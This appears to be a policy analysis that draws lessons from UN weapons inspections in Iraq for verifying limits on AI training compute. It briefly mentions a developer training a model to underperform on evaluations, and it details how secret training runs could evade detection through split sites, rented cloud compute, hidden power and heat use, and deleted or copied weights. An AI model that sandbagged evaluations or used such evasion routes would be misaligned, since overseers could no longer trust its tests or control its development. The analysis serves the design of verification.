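Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to annual gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Over three years, the 10^26 FLOP in the example would fall to between 1.7 × 10^25 and 6.8 × 10^23, a 25-fold spread.

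Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computation, or about two years of average progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the historical gain came from methods that save more computation as models get larger. If they are right, small models have improved more slowly than the average suggests, and a limit on small runs would take longer to go out of date.

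### Computation after initial training

A single limit on initial training also misses reinforcement learning and other further training, which can add abilities to a finished model with much less computation than the first run. The AI Act counts computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, toward the 10^25 total. The MIRI draft instead sets a separate, lower limit for further training and applies it to every model that existed before the agreement.

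Neither approach limits what a model computes while people use it. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much computation as it would to write 1,000. On some problems the extra computation improves results without changing the weights, so the model's training total stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign of a shift toward using more computation at inference. They warn that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training.

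### Remedies and the Iraqi experience

Lowering the threshold each year could offset improvements in algorithms. If the threshold fell threefold each year, the MIRI ban would drop from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. But the rate of improvement is uncertain, so any fixed schedule could be too fast or too slow, and a falling threshold would bring ever smaller operators under inspection. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so their draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

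Iraq's conduct over the extra missile limits suggests that, while inspectors are watching, a state may tolerate rules stricter than those it signed. New demands can also damage an inspectorate's credibility. UNMOVIC believed that the Council had asked for precisely defined tasks in 1999 partly to protect Iraq against "moving of the goalposts." A schedule for lowering limits, written into the original agreement, would be fairer than surprise reductions, even if it had to allow for corrections.

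Limits on the size of computing clusters resemble another rule from Iraq. UN monitors capped the volume of propellant mixers at 210 liters to make large rocket motors harder to produce. Iraq built new mixers that stayed within the cap and made each Al Fatah motor from five batches. It had trouble with quality, largely because its raw materials were inconsistent, but the cap did not stop it from working toward a large motor.

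The MIRI draft bans clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored sites. At 40% utilization, a cluster at that limit would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. It could therefore do a prohibited amount of further training in six months without exceeding the size limit. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same cluster could match the results of today's 10^24 run in about ten weeks. To stop operators from splitting a run as Iraq split its batches, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, a fast connection or a workload.

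Testing models directly would avoid relying on outdated FLOP counts. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark performance. But an inspected party can manipulate a test. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reported that Iraq had an undeclared project to convert SA-2 missiles and rigged their flight tests to stay under 150 km. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on an evaluation, or postpone the last stage of training until the inspectors had left.

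UNMOVIC did not have to rely on Iraq's test results because engineers can calculate a missile's potential range from its design. No one can reliably do the same for an AI model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model's weights exist.

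Giving a technical body the authority to revise the rules has the best support in the Iraqi record. UNMOVIC recommended that lists of dual-use equipment be based on updated technical assessments. Its missile panel reached a finding within two days, and Iraq accepted it within weeks. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

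Expert judgment still depends on access to data, as the unresolved case of the Al Fatah missile showed. The MIRI draft would require developers to hand over code, training data and a FLOP estimate before a monitored run begins, and inspectors could withhold approval until they were satisfied. Assessment came much later in Iraq, where the army already had some of the early, unguided Al Fatahs while UNMOVIC was still trying to establish the missile's range.

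## How were Iraq's hidden programs found, and would a secret training run leave similar traces?

UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programs mostly through evidence Iraq did not control, such as foreign suppliers' records, aerial photographs and chemical residue. Because it would need many chips and a lot of electricity, a secret training run would leave comparable evidence while it was under way, but much less after it finished.

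### From checking declarations to investigation

The Security Council expected Iraq to declare its weapons and UNSCOM to check the declarations and supervise the destruction. But at the start of this process, in April 1991, Iraq decided to keep two-thirds of its operational long-range missiles, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains its accounts of each weapons program. That summer Iraq began secretly destroying missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and the records of how it had made them. In March 1992 it admitted destroying the missiles.

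The secret destruction also removed the evidence that the weapons were gone, so UNSCOM had to establish how many weapons had existed and whether Iraq had destroyed them. Its inspectors dug up burial sites, sent fragments to laboratories, traced purchases and questioned staff.

The inspectors' main method was the material balance, which compared what Iraq had acquired with what it had used, lost or destroyed. It worked best for imported missiles. Iraq said it had bought 819, and the supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the engines' serial numbers. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 of the missiles, and in 1996 and 1997 inspectors excavated the remains and identified engines from 83. UNSCOM therefore accepted that 817 of the 819 were accounted for.

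An Iraqi inventory also listed seven missiles that Iraq had built itself and said it had destroyed. No foreign supplier could confirm how many Iraq had made, and inspectors found no remains. UNSCOM never verified what happened to them.

### The uranium enrichment equipment of 1991

The IAEA's inspections before the war had not revealed that Iraq was building secret plants to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. One method used calutrons, which bend a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field so that the lighter uranium-235 lands in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but most specialists thought they were obsolete.

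Calutrons need very large magnets, which are hard to move unseen. In June 1991, American reconnaissance images showed Iraq moving suspicious equipment. Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of one site for several days, and the equipment was gone by the time they got in. On 28 June the team caught up with a truck convoy near Fallujah and photographed the loads while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq declared its enrichment program on 7 July.

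The inspectors used the overhead images to decide where to go, but they needed photographs from the ground to prove what the equipment was. The same combination would be less conclusive for AI, because a calutron has a distinctive shape and few uses, whereas a truck full of AI servers looks like any other delivery to a data center.

### VX

VX is a nerve agent that can kill in very small doses. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on it. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of key precursors, the chemicals used to make VX. It had also bought about 650 tonnes of other precursors.

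UNMOVIC credits the discovery to six kinds of evidence, combined with on-site inspections:

| Evidence | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Procurement data | Showed that Iraq had acquired large quantities of precursors |
| Former suppliers | Helped confirm the procurement data |
| Document searches | Produced some records of VX work |
| Interviews with scientists and technicians | Helped identify gaps in Iraq's declarations |
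| Defectors | Described efforts to put VX into weapons |
| Sampling | Detected chemicals that form when VX breaks down |

Purchases left a good trail because many people outside Iraq took part in them. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* counts more than 200 foreign suppliers to the chemical, biological and missile programs, about 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of shipping companies. Iraq could burn its own contracts and customs forms but not the copies abroad. Inspectors also read the markings on crates, examined bank accounts and interviewed the truck drivers who had delivered the goods. Iraq did not know exactly which suppliers had cooperated, so it often named companies that the inspectors had not heard of.

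None of this evidence established how much VX Iraq had made. The production documents covered 1988, but Iraq offered nothing verifiable for 1990. Some suppliers never answered UNSCOM, so it could not confirm the purchase of several hundred tonnes of essential precursors. Iraq said it had poured 1.5 tonnes of VX onto the ground. UNSCOM's samples from the site contained traces of a breakdown product and a stabilizer, but UNSCOM could not determine from them how much VX Iraq had dumped.

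Iraq also denied that it had ever put VX into weapons. In 1998 one national laboratory found VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed. Iraq disputed the result, so UNSCOM had three laboratories test more fragments. All three reported finding a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, which was not necessarily VX. UNSCOM's outside experts concluded that the findings contradicted Iraq's claim that the warheads had never held chemical agents.

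Inspectors had first examined such fragments in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998. UNMOVIC recommended sampling routinely from the start and introduced new rules to make the results harder to dispute. At least two outside laboratories would test each sample, Iraq would receive a portion, and UNMOVIC would keep another for reference. In March 2003, VX was still on UNMOVIC's list of unresolved disarmament tasks.

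### Growth media and the biological program

Early sampling misled the inspectors at Al Hakam, Iraq's biological weapons plant. They first visited in September 1991, after Iraq had cleaned the site, and the one laboratory that tested their samples found no biological agents. On later visits they noticed air defenses around the perimeter and bunker-like buildings, and they saw a weak economic case for the animal feed protein the plant was supposed to make. They suspected that Iraq had planned to use the plant for weapons but had no evidence that it had done so.

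The evidence came from growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. Inspectors identified a foreign supplier from the original packaging of materials they found in Iraq, and the supplier told them what types and quantities it had sold. Iraq had bought far more than its small biotechnology industry could use. UNSCOM confronted Iraq with this evidence, and on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk.

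UNSCOM later published Iraq's account of the four main types of media, in kilograms:

| Medium | Acquired | Used to make agents | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 |
| Total | 32,160 | 13,213 | 923 | 18,023 |

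By this account, Iraq acquired 32.2 tonnes of growth media and had 18.0 tonnes left in 1991. Iraq could not explain the missing 14.1 tonnes while it denied having a weapons program. In 1991 it had prepared a cover story, with documents saying that the health ministry had sent the media to hospitals in regions where there had been riots, which would explain why nobody could trace it. Iraq later said that 13.2 tonnes had gone into biological agents and 0.9 tonnes had been lost or wasted.

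The columns add up to within one kilogram of the total, which is suspiciously exact given Iraq's claim that it had destroyed the program's records. Iraq acknowledged that it had calculated the amount used from its estimates of how much agent it had made, including failed batches. UNSCOM knew of more than 600 kg of imports that Iraq had not declared. It also concluded that Iraq had probably chosen the figure for lost peptone to make the balance come to zero. Iraq said thieves had taken most of that peptone from a school where staff had stored it during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to believe that no growth media had ever been there.

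The undeclared imports and the missing peptone total about 1.3 tonnes, only 4% of what Iraq declared, but small gaps can matter. Iraq said it had used 45 kg of peptone to make 340 liters of *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gas gangrene. At the same yield, the missing 705 kg of peptone would have made about 5,300 liters. UNSCOM estimated that Iraq could have made at least 15 times the amount it declared.

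UNSCOM also compared Iraq's claimed output with the capacity of its fermentors, the tanks in which the bacteria grew. Iraq said the fermentors had stood idle for long periods, partly for lack of spare parts, and that many batches had failed. But UNSCOM had evidence that spare parts were available, and the claimed idle periods included months in 1990 when the plants were under orders to produce as much as possible. UNSCOM thought Iraq might have made at least three times as much anthrax as it admitted.

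### Hussein Kamel and the Haidar Farm documents

Iraq admitted producing biological agents more than five weeks before Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, left for Jordan on 8 August 1995. His defection therefore did not reveal that the biological program existed, although people often credit it with doing so. UNSCOM had told the Council in April that Iraq had probably bought the growth media to make weapons. Inspectors also had evidence before he defected that the VX program was larger than declared.

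It did lead to much fuller admissions. Later that month Iraq said it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads and deployed them for use in the war. It also admitted making agents at two civilian sites, an agricultural research center at Fudaliyah and the Al Dawrah vaccine plant, which inspectors had accepted as legitimate.

After Kamel left, Iraq gave UNSCOM documents that it said had been hidden at Haidar Farm, which inspectors called the chicken farm. The documents totaled more than a million pages and included detailed plans for missile production and many reports on chemical weapons research. Only about 200 documents concerned biological weapons, and many of those were copies of foreign journal articles. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had handed over selected categories of documents and kept the rest.

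UNSCOM learned from the papers that Iraq had seriously misled it for four years, and it withdrew earlier favorable findings that had relied on Iraqi declarations. Iraq blamed Kamel for the concealment, but UNSCOM found that ministries had known of some of the banned or undeclared work. Inspectors now wanted proof of every claim. In UNMOVIC's view, this left Iraq trying to prove that it had nothing more to declare, which is often impossible.

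UNMOVIC concluded that a thorough inspection system could not miss an entire program of this kind. The biological case supports that conclusion, but it also shows that inspectors may not identify every site involved. They learned that Iraq was probably making biological agents, but they would not have known that Al Dawrah had made them if Iraq had not said so. Defectors can also be wrong or dishonest, as their false claims before the 2003 war showed.

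### The R-400A bombs

The R-400A was a version of an Iraqi aerial bomb intended for biological agents. It had a protective lining and black stripes on the casing. Iraq said it had made 175 of them and set aside another 25 bombs without the lining or stripes. It said it had filled 157 of these 200 bombs and destroyed all 157 in July 1991 at Al Aziziyah.

The figure of 157 came from a diary entry that recorded the destruction of that many R-400 bombs, with no mention that they were biological. Iraq had earlier declared 166 filled bombs. After it produced the diary, it reduced the number filled with aflatoxin, a poison made by mold, from 16 to 7 so that the total would match. Iraq acknowledged that its figures for each agent were estimates.

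By 1998 inspectors had found the remains of up to 60 of these bombs. Laboratories detected botulinum toxin in three bombs but found no anthrax in the remains, although Iraq said it had filled 50 bombs with anthrax. A photograph showed biological R-400 bombs at an undeclared site in October 1991, three months after Iraq claimed to have destroyed them all.

More digging could have raised the count without showing whether every bomb was accounted for, because fragments show only the minimum number Iraq destroyed. Inspectors also needed to know how many Iraq had made. Finding all 157 wrecks and 43 empty bombs would have accounted for every bomb if Iraq had made exactly 200, but would have left 20 missing if it had made 220. UNSCOM had production documents showing that more than 200 were available for biological use, but it could not establish the true number.

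UNSCOM also tried to set an upper limit on the number of R-400 bombs by asking Iraq to account for their parachute tail sections, since Iraq could not have completed more bombs than it had tails. Iraq supplied the information, but inspectors left in 1998 before they had fully checked it in the field. Even a reliable count of tails would not have shown which bombs held anthrax and which held chemical agents.

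If UN staff had watched the destruction, they could have counted the bombs and sampled their contents. Inspectors instead arrived afterward and had to rely on fragments and changing Iraqi accounts. The imported missiles were easier to account for because someone outside Iraq knew how many Iraq had received.

### How large a hidden training run would be

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, would need about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second to finish in 90 days. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilization, so the developer would need roughly 32,000 H100s.

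If each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run would draw about 45 MW, roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes. Over 90 days it would use about 97 GWh. A developer willing to wait a year would need about 8,000 chips and 11 MW, and newer chips would reduce the number further.

Smaller runs need proportionally less. The last column of the table shows how many sites of each size could share a run of 10^26 FLOP if splitting it did not reduce efficiency.

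| Run completed in 90 days | H100 chips | Power | Sites needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | 100 |

The limit in an agreement therefore determines how hard it is to detect cheating. The MIRI draft discussed earlier would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A developer could break that rule with 320 chips and less electricity than many hospitals use.

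*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the American research organization RAND, focuses on computing that takes thousands of AI chips for several months. It proposes six ways to verify an agreement, of which three use technology on or near the chips and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually be confident of catching violations on that scale, though much of the technology does not exist yet. They did not set out to detect a run as small as 320 chips.

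### Satellite images, heat and electricity

Satellites can photograph details smaller than a meter, which is enough to show the cooling equipment on a data center's roof. Infrared sensors can also detect the heat a data center gives off. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as especially promising because the heat from so many chips is hard to hide. Nearly all of the 45 MW in the example would leave the building as heat.

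Wasil and colleagues note that a state could put the chips underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Forty-five megawatts would warm a river flowing at ten cubic meters per second by about one degree Celsius. In a river with a hundred times that flow, the change would be too small to notice.

An easier way to cheat would be to build an ordinary-looking data center and lie about what it does. Images of Al Hakam could show its air defenses and bunkers but not what was in its fermentors, and a commercial data center would not need bunkers. Satellite images can help inspectors find large undeclared buildings, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Baker and colleagues class such images as a less robust supplement to their six main methods.

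Electricity data are similarly limited. If inspectors could measure the power reaching a site, they could estimate how many chips it supplied and the most computation those chips could perform. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may be too imprecise to expose anything but large violations. The operator could also disguise the demand or build next to a power station so that the electricity never crosses the public grid. Where the state owns the grid company, the inspected party would control the records.

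Old images and meter readings would at least remain after the run. The photograph from October 1991 contradicted Iraq's account of the R-400 bombs years later. An inspectorate that regularly archived satellite images could check whether a building gave off heat in months when its owner said it was empty.

### Suppliers, purchases and staff

The Iraqi experience with suppliers applies well to AI chips. A few companies make most of them, and chips can carry serial numbers, as Iraq's imported missile engines did. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for large payments to chip makers and for chip imports that exceed what a country's declared data centers could use. A chip registry would make it easier to compare imports with declared data centers.

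A determined buyer could use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. After governments restricted chemical exports in the 1980s, Iraq similarly used front companies, middlemen and false end-user certificates to obtain more than a thousand tonnes of precursors, but many of those purchases still left records abroad. A state that made its own chips would leave far fewer such records. Inspectors would then depend on the host's factory records, as inspectors in Iraq did when they tried to count the R-400A bombs.

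Purchase records would also prove less about AI than they did about biological weapons. Iraq had no lawful need for tens of tonnes of growth media, so the quantity alone was incriminating. A company can have many lawful uses for 32,000 AI chips. Inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious if chips disappeared after delivery, but they could learn little about a secret run from the presence of chips in a known data center.

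People would know about the run too. Engineers would have to prepare the data and keep the chips working, and others would build and guard the site. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programs and interviews could start with relatively little preparation because they need no new technology. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

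Interviews in Iraq show that it can be hard to keep accounts consistent. In 1995 scientists, workers and a veterinary surgeon described in detail how biological R-400 bombs were tested on animals. Iraq later denied that the tests took place, and UNSCOM found the denial hard to reconcile with these descriptions. But hundreds of interviews did not give inspectors a complete history of the biological program.

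A host could also stop employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular in-person meetings, so that staff do not have to make contact first. They cite the American securities fraud program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Money would be less persuasive in a country where informants risked prison or death, unless they and their families could leave.

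The methods used in Iraq might also be too slow. Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, but Iraq did not admit its purpose until July 1995. A training run might last only 90 days. The same methods could expose it afterward, but by then the developer would have the model.

### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a training run across many small sites would weaken most of the physical evidence. Each of ten 4.5 MW sites would be easier to disguise than a single 45 MW site. Baker and colleagues list large, scattered collections of chips among the things verification would have to rule out.

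The cheater would have difficulty moving enough data between sites. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine the changes to their weights. For a model with a trillion weights, each site would have to send about two terabytes per full exchange, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the sites did this after every training step, the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

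The sites could instead combine their changes once every few hundred steps, which would cut the traffic by the same factor, and compression would reduce it further. This can make training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Inspectors therefore could not assume that chips without very fast links between them were harmless.

Memory also limits how small each site can be. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software must store working values as well as the weights. A trillion-weight model would need about 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The developer could run 160 sites of 200 chips, with each site drawing about 280 kW. It could not easily use sites of 16 chips, the largest unmonitored cluster under the MIRI draft, unless it trained a smaller model, moved data to slower memory or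 split each copy between sites.

Each extra site would also need a building, deliveries, an internet connection and people to maintain it. The cheater would be harder to spot from space but would have more suppliers to mislead and more employees who might talk. Inspectors would have to rely more on chip records and informants than on images.

### Rented computing

A developer could rent chips from cloud providers, which sell time on their own data centers, instead of building one. There would then be no unexplained building, shipment of chips or rise in electricity use. The example run would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

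A company that rents out chips keeps records of payments, accounts and how many chips each customer used, much as foreign banks kept records of Iraq's purchases. These records could lead investigators to the customer behind a secret training run. A cheater could divide the work among several providers and pay through different companies. Inspectors would then need to compare accounts across providers, since each provider might see only a small, ordinary customer.

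Cloud records would be most useful if the provider were independent of the developer and based in a cooperative country. A provider that helped hide the training run could record it as ordinary customer traffic. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips in a known data center had computed, because searching for hidden sites would not help.

A material balance could still be useful. The chips in a data center can perform only so much computation in a month, and inspectors could subtract the work the operator can document from that total. If 32,000 H100s ran for 90 days and the operator could document 80% of the computation, the remaining 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for a training run at twice the EU threshold. The operator could attribute the gap to idle chips or to long jobs that crashed. Iraq made similar excuses about its fermentors, and UNSCOM could challenge them because it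 had evidence about spare parts and production orders.

### Copying and deleting weights

Iraq's biological and chemical weapons left traces that lasted for years. Inspectors found live anthrax spores at a disposal site at Al Hakam, and in 1998 laboratories measured mustard agent from old Iraqi shells at 94 to 97% purity. Deleted model weights leave no comparable trace. Ordinary deletion may leave the data recoverable until new data replace them, but overwriting removes the data. If the operator encrypted the weights, destroying the key alone would make every copy encrypted with it unreadable.

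Inspectors therefore have no close equivalent to sampling once a careful operator has cleaned its drives. Logs, messages between employees and forgotten backups might survive, but these are documents, and they survive only if someone makes a mistake or decides to keep them.

Copying is harder still to control. Iraq could not turn one bomb into two without more metal and more agent, so inspectors always had materials to count. Copying a model's weights requires only storage space. Inspectors who knew how much computation a developer had used could tell that it might have trained a model, but not how many copies it had made.

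Individuals could keep banned material without being ordered to. According to Iraqi officials, an engineer kept three gyroscopes from banned missiles at home as a "souvenir" and later gave them to a secret project. An employee could similarly keep a copy of a model's weights, and the employer would not find anything missing.

A state that admitted a secret run and said it had deleted the model would create the same uncertainty that Iraq did in 1991. Inspectors could recover logs and confirm that the run had taken place, just as UNSCOM confirmed that Iraq had made VX, but they could not confirm that the model was gone. The Council tried to stop Iraq's secret destruction with resolution 707, but only after most of it had happened. An AI agreement could ban unsupervised deletion from its first day and require developers to preserve logs and the intermediate versions of the weights saved during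 training. Those records would help inspectors reconstruct a run but would not reveal a copy that someone had already taken away.

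## How were declared dual-use factories monitored?

UNSCOM monitored declared dual-use factories with declarations, cameras, tags and surprise visits. Inspectors could watch these factories while they were running, whereas they had to reconstruct Iraq's past programs from old records and residue. The system made large missile projects hard to hide, but it was much weaker at biological sites and produced more data than the inspectors could use.

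UNSCOM could not start building the full system until Iraq accepted the monitoring plan in November 1993. In January 1999, after its inspectors had left Iraq, UNSCOM (1999) told the Council that no single technique could detect violations with high confidence. It had combined many techniques, and knowledgeable inspectors on the ground were the most important part.

### Monitoring one factory

Iraq could lawfully run a plant that made solid-fuel motors for permitted missiles, but the same equipment might also have produced motors for prohibited ones.

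UNSCOM began monitoring each plant with a baseline inspection. It sent Iraq a standard form for reporting what the plant had and could do. A team of experts then visited, followed the production process from start to finish, assessed the plant's capabilities, and decided which machines to tag and where cameras would help. Teams did this at 33 missile-related sites in early 1994.

The results went into a site protocol, a monitoring plan written for that plant alone. It specified how often inspectors should visit, what they should check, and which reports Iraq had to file.

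Every six months Iraq declared each plant's projects, equipment and production. It also had to tell UNSCOM when it moved equipment at the most important missile plants or planned to launch a missile.

Inspectors put tamper-proof tags on important machines so they could keep an inventory and notice if someone had moved or interfered with one. They also tagged some of the army's permitted missiles so that engineers could not modify one without leaving evidence.

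Cameras filmed the most important stages of production, such as mixing, casting and curing the propellant. They could send pictures to a control room in Baghdad, where inspectors used them to estimate the plant's output. Cameras at engine test stands recorded the tests Iraq had declared and could also reveal undeclared ones.

A resident team from UNSCOM's monitoring center in Baghdad visited the plant, usually without notice. They checked the tags, watched the work and questioned the staff. They compared what they saw with Iraq's declaration, the camera footage and notifications of imported equipment. If the plant had declared ten motors but the footage showed workers casting fifteen, Iraq would have had to explain the other five.

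Specialists flew in for jobs the resident team could not do. When Iraq began testing its Samoud missile more often in late 1997, UNSCOM brought in precision scales and gauges to measure the missile's parts and fuel tanks and check whether the tested missiles matched the design Iraq had declared.

Inspectors could also take samples, search computers and files, or hold formal interviews. The resident missile teams did not do so regularly, and UNSCOM thought they might have to start.

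### The size of the system

UNSCOM's database eventually listed more than 300 sites, of which missile sites were the fewest. Chemical monitoring covered pesticide plants and refineries. Biological monitoring extended to breweries and drug factories, because a small building with simple equipment is enough to make biological agents.

The detailed figures in the January 1999 report are for missile monitoring:

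| Missile monitoring | Number |
|---|---|
| Cameras | 74, at 15 facilities |
| Tagged pieces of dual-use equipment | 38 |
| Technical inspectors on the resident team | 5 to 7 |
| Inspections by resident teams | About 350 a year |
| Length of each twice-yearly declaration | About 1,000 pages |
| Visiting teams since 1994 | More than 40 |

A few inspectors carried out nearly one inspection a day and had about 2,000 pages of declarations to check each year. UNSCOM estimated that it would need to more than double the resident missile team. It also warned that the inspectors' training and expertise were declining to a level that could jeopardize the work.

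### What the inspectors caught

UNSCOM found Iraq's missile declarations generally complete and correct, but Iraq was sometimes slow to report new work. In 1995 it began developing a facility to make ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel, without telling UNSCOM. Inspectors discovered a pilot plant early the next year at a site that was not on their list, so cameras and tags at known factories would not have revealed it.

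UNSCOM established that Iraq had imported prohibited gyroscopes in 1995 for use in long-range missiles. Monitoring had not prevented the purchase, but investigators could prove it within a few years.

### Did monitoring deter Iraq?

UNMOVIC concluded that monitoring deterred Iraq from resuming prohibited work. Its best evidence is the timing of Iraq's missile work. Iraq hid some missile projects from inspectors in 1992 and 1993, but halted them once the monitoring system was fully operational. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq resumed prohibited missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. In those years it developed the Al Samoud 2 missile and nearly doubled the range of its anti-ship cruise missiles.

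The word "only" is too strong. UNSCOM itself reported that Iraq engaged in "undeclared and even proscribed missile related activities" during the years of monitoring, and the gyroscopes are one example. The record better supports the narrower claim that Iraq's violations were smaller while monitoring was running.

| Period | UN inspectors | Trade embargo | Prohibited missile activity |
|---|---|---|---|
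| 1992–1993 | Disarmament inspections without full monitoring | In force | Some hidden projects |
| 1994–1998 | Full monitoring | In force, with supervised oil sales after 1996 | Smaller violations, including the gyroscope imports |
| 1999–2002 | None until November 2002 | In force, but Iraq evaded it to buy missile engines | Al Samoud 2 |

Sanctions are a rival explanation for Iraq's restraint, but they cannot account for the whole pattern, because the embargo was already in force when Iraq was hiding projects in 1992 and 1993. The embargo's effect varied over time, though. Iraq got around it to import engines for the Al Samoud 2 while the inspectors were away, and easier access to parts may explain some of the new missile work.

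Iraq also had reason to fear an attack. The effect of that threat is hard to separate from the effect of monitoring, because a hidden project would provoke an attack only if someone found it, and Iraq had less to fear from discovery if it carried no consequences. UNMOVIC itself called the military, political and economic pressure behind the inspections "crucial."

Engineering progress may also have played a part. Iraq was already testing the Samoud more often before the inspectors left, and a longer-range version might have been the next step even if they had stayed.

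If monitoring alone had restrained Iraq, it should have resumed work on chemical and biological weapons as well after 1998. The inspectors who returned in 2002 found no evidence that it had. So sanctions, fear of attack or a change in Iraq's priorities must also have mattered, at least for those weapons.

UNMOVIC also cites interviews in which Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis described the inspections as a deterrent. The interviewees knew more about Iraq's motives than the inspectors did, but some of them had helped mislead the inspectors for years. UNMOVIC was judging a system it had inherited and wanted others to learn from.

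Monitoring probably restrained Iraq's missile program, but the evidence does not show that it would have worked without sanctions and the threat of force.

### Predictable visits

UNSCOM assumed that its chance of catching a violation would grow over time. If each visit independently has a 5% chance of exposing a hidden project, twenty visits have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20).

That calculation fails if the host can predict the visits. Iraq tracked the inspectors closely and seems to have worked out when and where many inspections would happen. It could stop work or move equipment beforehand, so a visit it expected added little to the odds of detection. UNSCOM warned against creating "sanctuaries in time," periods when Iraq could be confident that no inspectors would come.

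Most monitoring visits were also to sites that Iraq had declared. UNSCOM considered visits to other sites essential, but it needed good information to choose them. It searched more widely when it could not account for old weapons. For example, Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and UNSCOM thought it might have to inspect ammunition depots regularly if the shells were never found.

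### Problems with cameras

Some of the cameras were in the wrong place. Sunlight blinded them at certain times of day. Dust covered the lenses, power cuts left rooms dark at night, and the heat stopped some cameras from transmitting. Inspectors also needed a lot of time to review the footage.

Iraq often avoided using a machine once a camera was pointed at it. This kept the machine out of prohibited work, but the inspectors learned little about what Iraq was doing elsewhere. Iraq could also replace a large machine with several small ones. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had been able to make militarily significant amounts of chemical agent with groups of small units designed for pilot production.

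Cameras that watched vehicles entering and leaving a site gave a rough idea of how busy it was. They sometimes showed Iraq preparing for an inspection or moving equipment out before an expected air strike.

UNMOVIC judged the cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones. A camera can show an engine firing or a worker casting a motor. Film of a fermentor shows that the tank is in use but not what is growing in it, just as film of AI chips would not show what they were computing.

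### Too much data

UNSCOM asked Iraq for a great deal of information in case it proved useful later, but much of it never did. Iraq had to compile the data and the inspectors had to log and file it, even if nobody analyzed it. Few inspectors became experts on the declarations. Some of the information helped inspectors check whether a site's reports were consistent from year to year and matched its activity.

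UNMOVIC later proposed shorter declarations focused on key points. For biological sites, it wanted to list equipment that was critical to a process, hard to replace and easy to recognize. An inspector can check a short list of such items during a visit.

The inspectors also had trouble managing their own records. They lost or misplaced some documents, and others were stolen. Teams from different weapons disciplines sometimes arrived at the same site at once. A team might visit what it thought was a new site and find that another team inspected it regularly.

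UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) describes a database that addressed many of these problems. It linked information about each site to the original documents, kept earlier versions of every entry and mapped the sites. Inspectors could search all 975 gigabytes of UNMOVIC's data by keyword, but this was in November 2003, eight months after they had left Iraq.

### Rules for taking samples

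Sampling could reveal work that cameras and declarations had missed, but early teams took too few samples. In August 1991 inspectors at Salman Pak, a biological research site, saw no point in sampling some laboratories that Iraq had emptied and cleaned. UNMOVIC later thought that sampling them would have had a significant chance of finding traces of biological agents.

Inspectors likewise visited the Al Dawrah vaccine plant from 1991 to 1995 without sampling the equipment or obtaining the production log. They never questioned the regular staff, who must have noticed the new walls and the change in who paid their salaries.

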